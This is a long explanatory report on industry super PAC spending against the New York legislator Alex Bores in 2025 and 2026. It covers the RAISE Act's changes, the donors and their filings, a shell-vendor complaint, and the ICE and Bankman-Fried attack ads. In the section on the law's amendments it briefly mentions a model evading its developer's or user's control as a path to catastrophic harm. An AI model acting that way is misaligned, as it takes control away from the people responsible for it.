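# Industry super PACs against AI safety legislators in the United States, 2025 to 2026

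## The law, the race and the competing explanations

In 2025 and 2026, investors and executives with ties to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the artificial intelligence (AI) developer OpenAI and the data-analytics company Palantir funded Leading the Future, a political network that wants Congress, rather than the states, to write the rules for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for the US House of Representatives. Bores had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a state law that sets safety and disclosure duties for developers of the most capable AI models. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

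Accounts differ on why the industry campaigned against Bores. He says that companies were protecting themselves from regulation. The network's organisers argue that state AI laws harm the country, and they placed him in a movement of "doomers", a hostile term for people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Judging between these accounts takes some knowledge of American campaign finance, the law itself and the district where Bores ran.

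### Campaign money and preemption

American law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate for Congress, but not how much a donor may give to a super PAC (political action committee). A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Anyone who raises money for such spending must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within ten days of passing $1,000 in a calendar year, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation.

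Super PACs mostly make independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a communication, such as a television advertisement or a mailing, that openly urges people to vote for or against a particular federal candidate, and that the spender produced without coordinating with any campaign or party. The spender must report it to the FEC, so anyone can look up how much a super PAC spent for or against a given candidate.

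A 501(c)(4) nonprofit discloses less than a super PAC. It is a tax-exempt advocacy group that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, and journalists often call its funds "dark money". The Leading the Future network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, and the super PAC Leading the Future, which has one arm for Democratic races (Think Big) and one for Republican races (American Mission). The rival Public First network, which favours stricter AI rules, also combines super PACs with a nonprofit. FEC filings therefore give a minimum for what either side spent on persuasion.

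The two networks disagree most sharply over preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one directed federal agencies to challenge such laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding. Congress could go further. Trump proposed a framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules and leave the subject to a national standard, but Newsday (2026) found in June 2026 that Washington had made little progress and that the industry remained essentially unregulated at the federal level. Preemption without a federal standard would therefore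 leave developers with almost no AI-specific rules, while preemption with a strict one could require more of them than New York's law requires.

### The RAISE Act

Bores turned to AI in 2024. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, but he thought Congress was unlikely to make them binding, as he explained in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, a profile from early 2026. He wanted to avoid a repeat of what tobacco companies did when they knew their products caused cancer and kept denying it. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn senator who had already passed technology bills over the industry's objections, sponsored the measure in the state Senate.

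According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a memo that Bores released with the bill said AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The first text, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, made all four legal duties. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. It would also have barred them from retaliating against an employee who warned them or the state attorney general of an unreasonable risk.

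Bores took his draft to contacts in the industry, to the dismay of some of his allies, and the audits and employee protections were both removed before the final vote. He told MultiState that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct that the employee protections addressed. The first text capped fines at 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and at 15 per cent for a later violation. The new text replaced these with caps of $10 million and $30 million, which were lower for developers that had spent more than $200 million, including the biggest companies.

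Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Press accounts often shorten this to a hundred deaths, which leaves out the injuries. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a model's help, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which it defined by the computation used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations) and its cost.

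Such a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The strongest provision barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

That prohibition was dropped during the governor's review. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", under which she signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders introduce a second bill that changes it. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's AI safety law, SB 53, or veto the bill. She and Bores agreed on a version that used much of the Californian wording and kept several of his provisions. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her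 approval message, where she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, in January, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relies on a law firm's client alert. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

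| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Employee protections | Yes | No | No |
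| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; within 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The amendments also strengthened the act in some ways. They halved the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and added a third way for a model to cause one, by evading the control of its developer or user. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. A large developer, now defined as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the office regular summaries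 of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, mainly publishing a short report on each new model and reporting incidents.

Bores calls the amended law the strongest AI safety law in the country, while industry allies say it was much reduced. The added burden looks modest for a company that already complies with California's law, in force since January 2026. The company must report incidents within three days, where California allows fifteen, file a disclosure statement every two years, and pay a share of the new office's costs. The largest fine for failing to publish or report is $3 million, which is at most 0.6 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Newsday reported that Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one. The group still continued its campaign against the sponsor.

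### Bores and the twelfth district

Bores, who was 35 during the campaign, grew up in Manhattan and joined Palantir soon after graduating from Cornell. He worked there from 2014 to 2019 and says he left over the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. He earned a master's degree in computer science, worked at several start-ups, and was elected to the Assembly in 2022 after winning the primary by fewer than 500 votes.

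New York's 12th congressional district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest in the country. It is also one of the most Democratic, so the winner of the Democratic primary can expect to win the seat. More than half a dozen Democrats entered the primary to succeed Jerry Nadler, who announced his retirement after more than three decades in Congress. Bores's main rival was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to Nadler. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, also ran, as did George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump.

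Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, so Leading the Future could defeat the law's author and still see a supporter of the law go to Congress. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, told Newsday that his side would "win either way".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Both chambers of the New York legislature pass the RAISE Act. |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches, with more than $100 million in commitments. |
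| September 2025 | Nadler announces his retirement; Bores enters the race soon afterwards. |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future names Bores as its first target. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, launch Public First. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws, and Leading the Future releases its first advertisement against Bores. |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition of amendments. |
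| February 2026 | The AI developer Anthropic announces a $20 million gift to Public First. |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments. |
| 23 June 2026 | Lasher wins the Democratic primary and Bores loses. |
| 3 November 2026 | Lasher wins the seat in the general election. |

The order of events is relevant to motive. Leading the Future announced its launch two months after the bill passed, and immediately said it would begin in states where legislators were writing AI bills: California, Illinois, Ohio and New York. It had chosen these states before Bores was a candidate for Congress.

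### Three explanations of the backlash

Much of the argument concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members came to believe that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and donors in the movement provided much of the early funding for AI safety, meaning research and advocacy to prevent such harm. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of EA's major funders. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after he had passed customers' deposits to his own trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Opponents of AI safety advocates could link them to a notorious felon through EA, although his crime had no connection with the case for or against regulating AI.

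The interest explanation is that the backlash comes from people who would bear the cost of AI rules, and would have come whoever proposed them. Bores (2026) makes this case in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, writing that the companies "don't want someone who understands their business regulating their business". The cost of complying with New York's amended RAISE Act can hardly have been the donors' only concern, since Leading the Future pledged at least $10 million against him, ten times the highest fine for a first violation. The explanation is more plausible if they also feared similar laws in other states, or a federal law that Bores helped write. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI safety laws, reads the campaign this way, as an attempt "to scare other legislators into submission".

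If financial interest is the main cause, most of the money should come from people with large holdings in AI companies. They should choose their targets by legislative record and influence, and a bill's sponsor with no link to effective altruism should be attacked as heavily as one with many. The advertisements should use whatever hurts the candidate locally, and should avoid AI wherever polls show that voters want it regulated. Public opposition would not stop the spending, because its purpose is to overcome or sidestep public opinion. The donors would want lawmakers elsewhere to drop their bills, and one conspicuous defeat of an opponent might be worth more to them than victories by a dozen candidates who were safe anyway. Fairshake, a super PAC financed by the cryptocurrency industry, is a precedent. It spent heavily in 2024 against politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency, who had no AI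 safety movement behind them to discredit. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, is also a co-leader of Leading the Future.

The credibility explanation holds that the backlash came because advocates lost trust through scandal, failed claims or their funding ties. Vlasto has argued something close to this: "When you look under the hood," he said of Bores, "you see he is part of this 'doomer' ecosystem". If so, hostility should follow the advocates' reputation more closely than the content of their bills. Some of the money should come from people with nothing to gain from weaker rules, including former supporters of the safety movement. A legislator with effective altruist donors should attract attacks that a colleague with the same policy but other donors does not. Lasher is a possible comparison because he supported the RAISE Act, though he did not write it. Advertisements about Bankman-Fried or failed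 predictions should move voters when campaigns test them. Polls should show that people have heard of the movement and distrust it, and preferably that their trust fell after some identifiable event. Candidates backed by the movement should do worse than similar candidates without its support, even in races where no industry super PAC spends.

Under the conviction explanation, the funders sincerely believe that AI rules would harm the country, regardless of their own gain. Leading the Future makes this case publicly. It called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China overtake the United States, and it says that it supports regulation as long as Congress leads. This explanation is the hardest of the three to test, because AI investors who believe that regulation is harmful will usually act like those who only fear for their returns.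 The informative cases are those where belief and financial interest would lead to different behavior. Sincere donors should have held the same opinion before they had money at stake, and they should accept a federal standard that binds their own companies and oppose state laws that would mainly burden their competitors. They should also choose targets in both parties based on the candidates' positions on state regulation, argue about AI in at least some of their advertisements, and keep spending when polls and election results go against them. Continued spending proves little on its own, since a large enough financial stake would also justify it.

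Leading the Future accepted the amended act. Donors who objected only to the original bill had won most of what they wanted by the end of December 2025, but the largest part of the spending against Bores came afterwards. They may have believed that he would try for the stricter version again in Washington. A wish to deter other legislators explains the timing just as well, without assuming anything about what Bores would do next.

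People on the other side also mixed the explanations. In his article, Bores described an industry defending its power, but in a statement to Newsday he called the race "one ideology versus another". Carson spoke of "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters. Schlossberg dismissed the contest as a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which applies the interest explanation equally to Bores's backers and his opponents.

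The three explanations can all be true. A company that stands to lose from a law has good reason to look for weaknesses in the law's supporters, and the weaknesses it finds may be real. Its owners may also sincerely believe their case against the law. A campaign's advertisements are therefore poor evidence of why its donors paid for them. Vlasto defended an attack on Bores's years at Palantir by saying, "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective." An advertisement featuring Bankman-Fried shows that a strategist expected the link to damage Bores among Manhattan Democrats. It does not show whether the donors would have spent the same money against a sponsor with no such link. Better evidence on that question is who the donors were, what they owned and whom else they attacked.

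## Who funded Leading the Future and what they stood to gain

Four people gave about 99 per cent of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed to the FEC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The other three named donors gave $850,000 between them.

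### From donor to advertisement

Most donors gave to the main committee, Leading the Future, which registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. It passed money to its Republican arm, American Mission, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, and those two paid for the campaigning. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, found that the main committee had reported no independent expenditures of its own by the end of April 2026.

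Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the main committee's filing for 2025, shows that the committee gave $5 million to each of its arms on 15 December. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists another $5 million to each on 24 February 2026. Each arm then paid a consulting company for television spots, mailings and text messages. Voters who wanted to know who funded an advertisement against Bores had to find Leading the Future in Think Big's filings, then find the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz in Leading the Future's.

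Some of the money went through other groups. The main committee gave $500,000 to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, on 9 October 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much more the nonprofit received, or from whom. The main committee also provided all the funding for American Mission Florida, a state committee that backed Byron Donalds for governor. Another super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of political money.

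### The gifts

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, half attributed to each founder | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
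| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 |
| By 31 December 2025 | Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir, apparently through his company Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 11 February 2026 | Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave their first $25 million before Bores was a candidate for Congress, and another $25 million after Governor Hochul had obtained an agreement to weaken the RAISE Act. They evidently wanted more than to defeat Bores or the RAISE Act.

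The main committee received no other large gifts after these. Citation Needed put the committee's total for the whole election at $75.1 million, which is the sum of the gifts in the table. The network therefore funded its campaigns in the primaries from March onwards, and in the general election, with money it already had by mid-February.

Lonsdale's donation is a third of one per cent of the total and the only disclosed one linked to Palantir. He now runs a venture capital firm, 8VC, so it is more accurate to attribute the donation to an investor who co-founded Palantir than to Palantir itself.

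### Why the totals disagree

Press reports put the network's funding at between $50 million and $140 million, partly because some count money promised and others count money received. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises a count by CNBC, describes the $100 million announced at the launch as "pledged commitments". Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* attributes $50 million of it to Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million to Brockman. Andreessen and Horowitz paid in full, and the Brockmans paid half. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million in September 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the New York Times.

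Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 and had more than $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. But filings show that the super PACs raised $50.8 million and entered 2026 with $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The difference may have been promised donations, or money held by Build American AI.

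Campaign Legal Center also arrived at $125 million, apparently by counting some of the money twice. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. The double counting may come from the main committee's filing for 2025, which lists the firm's gift and then lists the same money again under the founders' names. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) ties $100 million to the firm, probably for the same reason.

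In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The filings account for a little over half of that. The rest could include undisclosed gifts to Build American AI, unpaid pledges, or both.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, puts the Leading the Future network's direct spending on federal races at $34.8 million by 26 October 2026, most of it in primaries. The network still reported $34 million in hand, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Sledge's article. It had received about $76 million in gifts, which leaves roughly $42 million for advertising, overheads and transfers to other groups. Spending of $54 million or more by then would have to include money that the network's super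 PACs did not report, such as the nonprofit's.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million, August 2025 | Promises at the launch, of which about $75 million arrived |
| $50.3 million, 2025 | Everything the main committee received by 31 December, including $210,579 in bank interest |
| $50.8 million, 2025 | Gifts to the main committee and its two arms |
| Over $125 million, 2025 | A press figure for money raised; the filings confirm less than half |
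| Over $140 million, April 2026 | The network's own total for all its groups; the filings confirm about $76 million |
| $34.8 million, to 26 October 2026 | Direct spending for or against federal candidates |
| $37.3 million, whole election | The same kind of spending, as counted by Citation Needed |

### The launch

The organisers announced the network in the last week of August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had held talks beforehand. Lehane had helped launch Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the organisers used as their model, and he advised Brockman on his political giving. The backers chose Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, to run the network.

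OpenAI is not among the disclosed donors, and the Los Angeles Times found that the AI companies stressed their independence from the political groups. But the executive in charge of OpenAI's government relations reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a third of the group's disclosed money, though legally the gifts were their own.

The plan to back both parties annoyed the White House. In October 2025 a person "familiar with Trump's thinking" told NBC News that it was "inexplicable" for any company to fund a Schumer operative who was working to elect Democrats, and called it "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information. The network's first two TV ads, in December, praised a Republican and attacked Bores. Popular Information took this as a sign that the warning was working.

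The later figures only partly support the view that the network had fallen into line with the White House. By Citation Needed's count, it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats over the whole election. A national AI law would normally need some Democratic votes in the Senate, so donors who wanted preemption had a practical reason to support Democrats despite the White House's displeasure. Spending against candidates was more lopsided. It totaled about $8.2 million, essentially all of it against Bores and none against any Republican.

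### The complaint about shell companies

On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate how Leading the Future's two arms, Think Big and American Mission, reported their spending. Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its money, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about 94 per cent, or $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both are Delaware companies formed on 30 October 2025. They give mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, have no websites, and appear to have no clients outside the network.

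In the filings, Lantern's work ranges from polling and direct mail to television advertising, and Summit Ridge's includes website services and banking fees. The watchdog argues that a new company with one or two clients was unlikely to have done all this itself. It believes the companies passed the money on to other firms, whose names the super PACs were legally required to disclose.

Political committees must name anyone they pay more than $200 in a year, but they do not always have to name a vendor's own suppliers. The FEC set out the test in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It considered whether the vendor was a separate organisation, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and was free to work for other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these criteria. It cites earlier cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns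 that used vendors to disguise payments. For example, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through one of its consultants in exchange for his support.

The evidence is circumstantial, because public records do not show whether Lantern and Summit Ridge have any staff. The FEC's commissioners have also disagreed about the law. In 2022 three of them voted to dismiss a similar complaint because they thought a committee must name the final recipient only when the company in between is a mere conduit. If the two companies did no work themselves, they would probably count as conduits even under that narrower standard, but proving this would require the investigation that the watchdog requested.

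Bot Mutiny reports that by late October 2026 the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. The complaint is relevant to how open the network was with voters, but it has little bearing on the donors' motives, since it concerns who received the money and the main donors' names were already public.

### What the donors stood to lose

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies but does not develop frontier models, so New York could not have fined it under the RAISE Act. Its exposure came through its investments. The Los Angeles Times reported that the firm holds a large stake in OpenAI. The newspaper's *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the firm also had billions of dollars in AI start-ups, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and LM Arena, which ranks AI models.

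For a developer such as OpenAI, the capped fines in the bill that passed in June 2025 were a minor risk. The bill's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm could have cost far more, because a dispute over the open-ended term "unreasonable" might have delayed a major product. A delay would have been especially unwelcome to a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times expected the coming share sales to raise billions of dollars for the leading AI companies and their executives.

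Even a small risk of strict rules might justify the gifts. If a firm owned $5 billion of AI companies and new rules reduced their value by 1 per cent, it would lose $50 million, as much as Andreessen and Horowitz gave. The founders would bear only part of that loss, since most of a venture fund's gains go to its outside investors. But a successful campaign for preemption would protect them from every state's laws for years.

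OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had sought that protection before the super PAC existed. In 2025, both supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, which gave the donors a reason to try to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future registered later that summer. In September, Andreessen Horowitz published a memo arguing that the Constitution's commerce clause bars states from regulating AI companies. A leaked draft of Trump's executive order against state AI laws drew directly on the memo, according to Popular Information.

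Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats such interests as the main reason for the spending. It describes the donors as a very small group "deeply invested in developing and profiting from AI" and compares them with the oil and pharmaceutical companies that have long paid for influence over their own regulation. But its total of more than $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which funded the other side. Anthropic also develops frontier models but supports stricter rules for them, so a stake in AI regulation can explain why a company gets involved, but not which side it takes.

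Meta, the owner of Facebook, also had much to lose, but it took a different approach and concentrated on state politics, where legislators were writing most of the AI bills. It put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times, which cites Politico. The Nation (2026) lists two more Meta groups, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. Self-interest explains Meta's spending better than it explains Leading the Future's, because the money came from the company itself and went to the level of government that was regulating it.

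Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft used only their ordinary corporate PACs, which give limited sums to candidates of both parties, and the chip maker Nvidia had no PAC. These companies would also benefit if Congress overrode state laws. They may have been content to let others pay for the campaign, or cared less about the outcome than Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman did.

### The reasons they gave

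The donors and their representatives say the gifts defend the national interest. At the launch, McCune warned that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it American economic strength and national security. Vlasto and Moffatt said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, said in February 2026 that the group wanted a "smart national regulatory framework" that would protect consumers without handing control to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

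The companies' earlier lobbying partly tests these statements. Someone who objects only to a patchwork of state laws would probably ask for a national standard before, or along with, a ban on state rules. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz backed a ban when Congress had no national standard ready. They might reply that a few years without rules would do less harm than fifty different sets of rules. That position is coherent, but it goes further than their call for a national framework suggests, and it would also cost their companies the least.

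Brockman told Wired that his political giving, which also includes millions of dollars in support of Trump, serves OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Gizmodo's account of the interview, *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, describes him as seeing himself as an apolitical founder. He may well be sincere, but if helping OpenAI helps humanity, he has both an altruistic and a financial reason to make the same donation, and we can't tell from the donation which one motivated him. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's insistence that it is independent of the group, because it links the gifts to the company's own mission.

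FEC filings do not show why donors gave to Leading the Future. They list each donor's name and employer and the date and amount of the gift, which would be the same whether an investor wanted to protect his returns or feared that state laws would help China. The same person is also likely to have both motives, since people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to put their money and careers into it. A gift against the donor's financial interest would be better evidence of motive, but the filings include no clear example.

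The filings are a better test of the credibility explanation. If it were right, some money should have come from people with nothing to gain from weaker rules, but the named donors are an AI company, an AI executive and his wife, and technology investors, all of whom had something to gain. Critics without a financial stake may have lacked the means or the inclination to give on this scale, and some may be among the undisclosed donors to Build American AI, but the super PACs that attacked Bores did not depend on those critics' money.

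## What the advertisements against Bores told voters

Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Its first advertisement, in December 2025, was about AI, and its second, in January 2026, was about deportations. Most of the money paid for later advertisements, but journalists described few of them. The known parts of the campaign show which messages the network's strategists expected to work on Manhattan Democrats.

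### The RAISE Act and Bankman-Fried

Think Big reported its first spending against Bores on 10 December 2025, amid rumours that Governor Hochul might weaken the RAISE Act. It spent $118,350 on a 42-second advertisement, which was all it spent on independent expenditures in 2025, according to the FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026). Think Big reported the money as digital production and placement, although some press accounts said the advertisement was for television.

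Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, which draws on the Washington Post, quotes much of the script of an ad by Think Big. Think Big told viewers that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and claimed that his bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would crush innovation, eliminate jobs in New York and fail to keep people safe. It also claimed that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores, and asked whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The ad ended with a call for one national policy.

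According to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, the video showed a grim-faced Bores looming over the state capitol, set to ominous music. It showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended, then cut to Bankman-Fried as a prisoner. "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto said. Bores had co-hosted the fundraiser, but it raised money for Hochul, so the story was evidence of whom Bores associated with but not of who was funding his own campaign.

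Think Big promised "safe AI" and objected to Albany writing the rules. The published parts of the script did not suggest that AI should go unregulated, and the network attacked an AI safety law by claiming that it would not make people safe. This was a sensible approach to voters who were already worried. More than half of Americans had told the Pew Research Center that June that AI posed a high risk to society.

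The choice of Bankman-Fried suggests that the strategists did not expect effective altruism to alarm voters by itself. Few people outside technology and philanthropy probably know what the movement believes about AI, but anyone can recognize a man in a prison jumpsuit as a convict. Vlasto used the word "doomer" about Bores in interviews, but it does not appear in the published extracts from the advertisement.

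Voters may not have been the main audience. The primary was more than six months away, and $118,350 is a small sum to spend on online advertising in Manhattan. Hochul was still deciding what to do about the bill, which she signed nine days after Think Big reported the spending. Vlasto told the Post that Bores "just happened to be first, but he's not the last", which was a message for other politicians. Adam Billen of Encode AI thought the advertisement was meant to show those politicians which conduct had led to the punishment that followed.

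### Palantir and ICE

That punishment began on 23 January 2026, when Think Big reported spending $326,003 on a new advertisement. The 30-second advertisement attacked Bores over his years at Palantir, saying he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quotes a further claim that he had been "enabling ICE, and powering their deportations".

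ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news. Lasher travelled to Minneapolis that weekend to join the protests, and Bores, like most of the other candidates, had called for abolishing ICE. Vlasto gave a tactical reason for the new subject: "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue". The attack also targeted one of Bores's strengths. He was telling voters that he had quit Palantir over its ICE contract, and Bloomberg Government called this a key part of his message.

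Bores says he never worked on that contract, and that he declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract that he did work on. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, and his campaign said Palantir had used the software to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department, never for ICE.

Bores's time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, as City & State had already reported, and the work became controversial well before he left. For nearly a year and a half before his departure, he helped lead the company's strategic partnerships with the federal government. It is fair to say that he stayed for some time at a company that served ICE and earned good money there. Think Big went much further, claiming that he had built and sold the technology for ICE, which nothing published supports.

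The evidence does not completely rule it out either. A software company can sell the same product to several customers, so an engineer might write code that an agency uses without working on that agency's contract. The campaign's explanation of the patent covers only one system. Vlasto called on Bores to disclose which products he had worked on, for which clients, whether ICE had used them, and how much he had earned. These were reasonable questions, but the network asked them after its advertisements had already made the claim.

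In an extract from Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*, two current and three former Palantir employees called the campaign opportunistic. Some thought the advertisements misrepresented Bores's record. Others said that Palantir had changed its approach to working with ICE since he left, which would make it misleading to blame him for the agency's actions in 2026. They knew the company from the inside, but they may have been sympathetic to Bores, since some Palantir employees were donating to his campaign.

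Over the weekend, Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging "false and defamatory statements". It also wrote to the television stations, and complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on Friday for them to withdraw the advertisement before Monday. Think Big continued to run it, and City & State could not establish whether any station planned to take it down. Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist, told City & State that campaigns send such letters when they think an opponent has gone beyond the usual gamesmanship into "outright lying". But a letter is easy to send and gets a candidate some press coverage for his denial, so it is weak evidence that the claim was false.

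### Lonsdale's money

Bores could easily answer the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed Leading the Future. Vlasto responded that Lonsdale had given to its Republican arm, American Mission, not to Think Big, and the filings cited in Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) support this.

There is no evidence that Lonsdale's money paid for the ICE advertisement. But Vlasto was co-leader of the whole network as well as Think Big's treasurer, and the same main committee funded both arms. Lonsdale was therefore supporting an organisation that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen, who were major donors to Trump according to Newsday, did help pay for the advertisement, which condemned Bores for assisting deportations, although ICE was not why they opposed him.

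### Mailers, text messages and the final weeks

At the start of February, Leading the Future ran another social media ad about Palantir, this one pointing out that the company's employees were donating to Bores. Meanwhile, Think Big began sending mail and text messages. It reported at least seven mailings before the primary, most costing about $82,000 each. The similar prices suggest that it was mailing much the same list of households each time.

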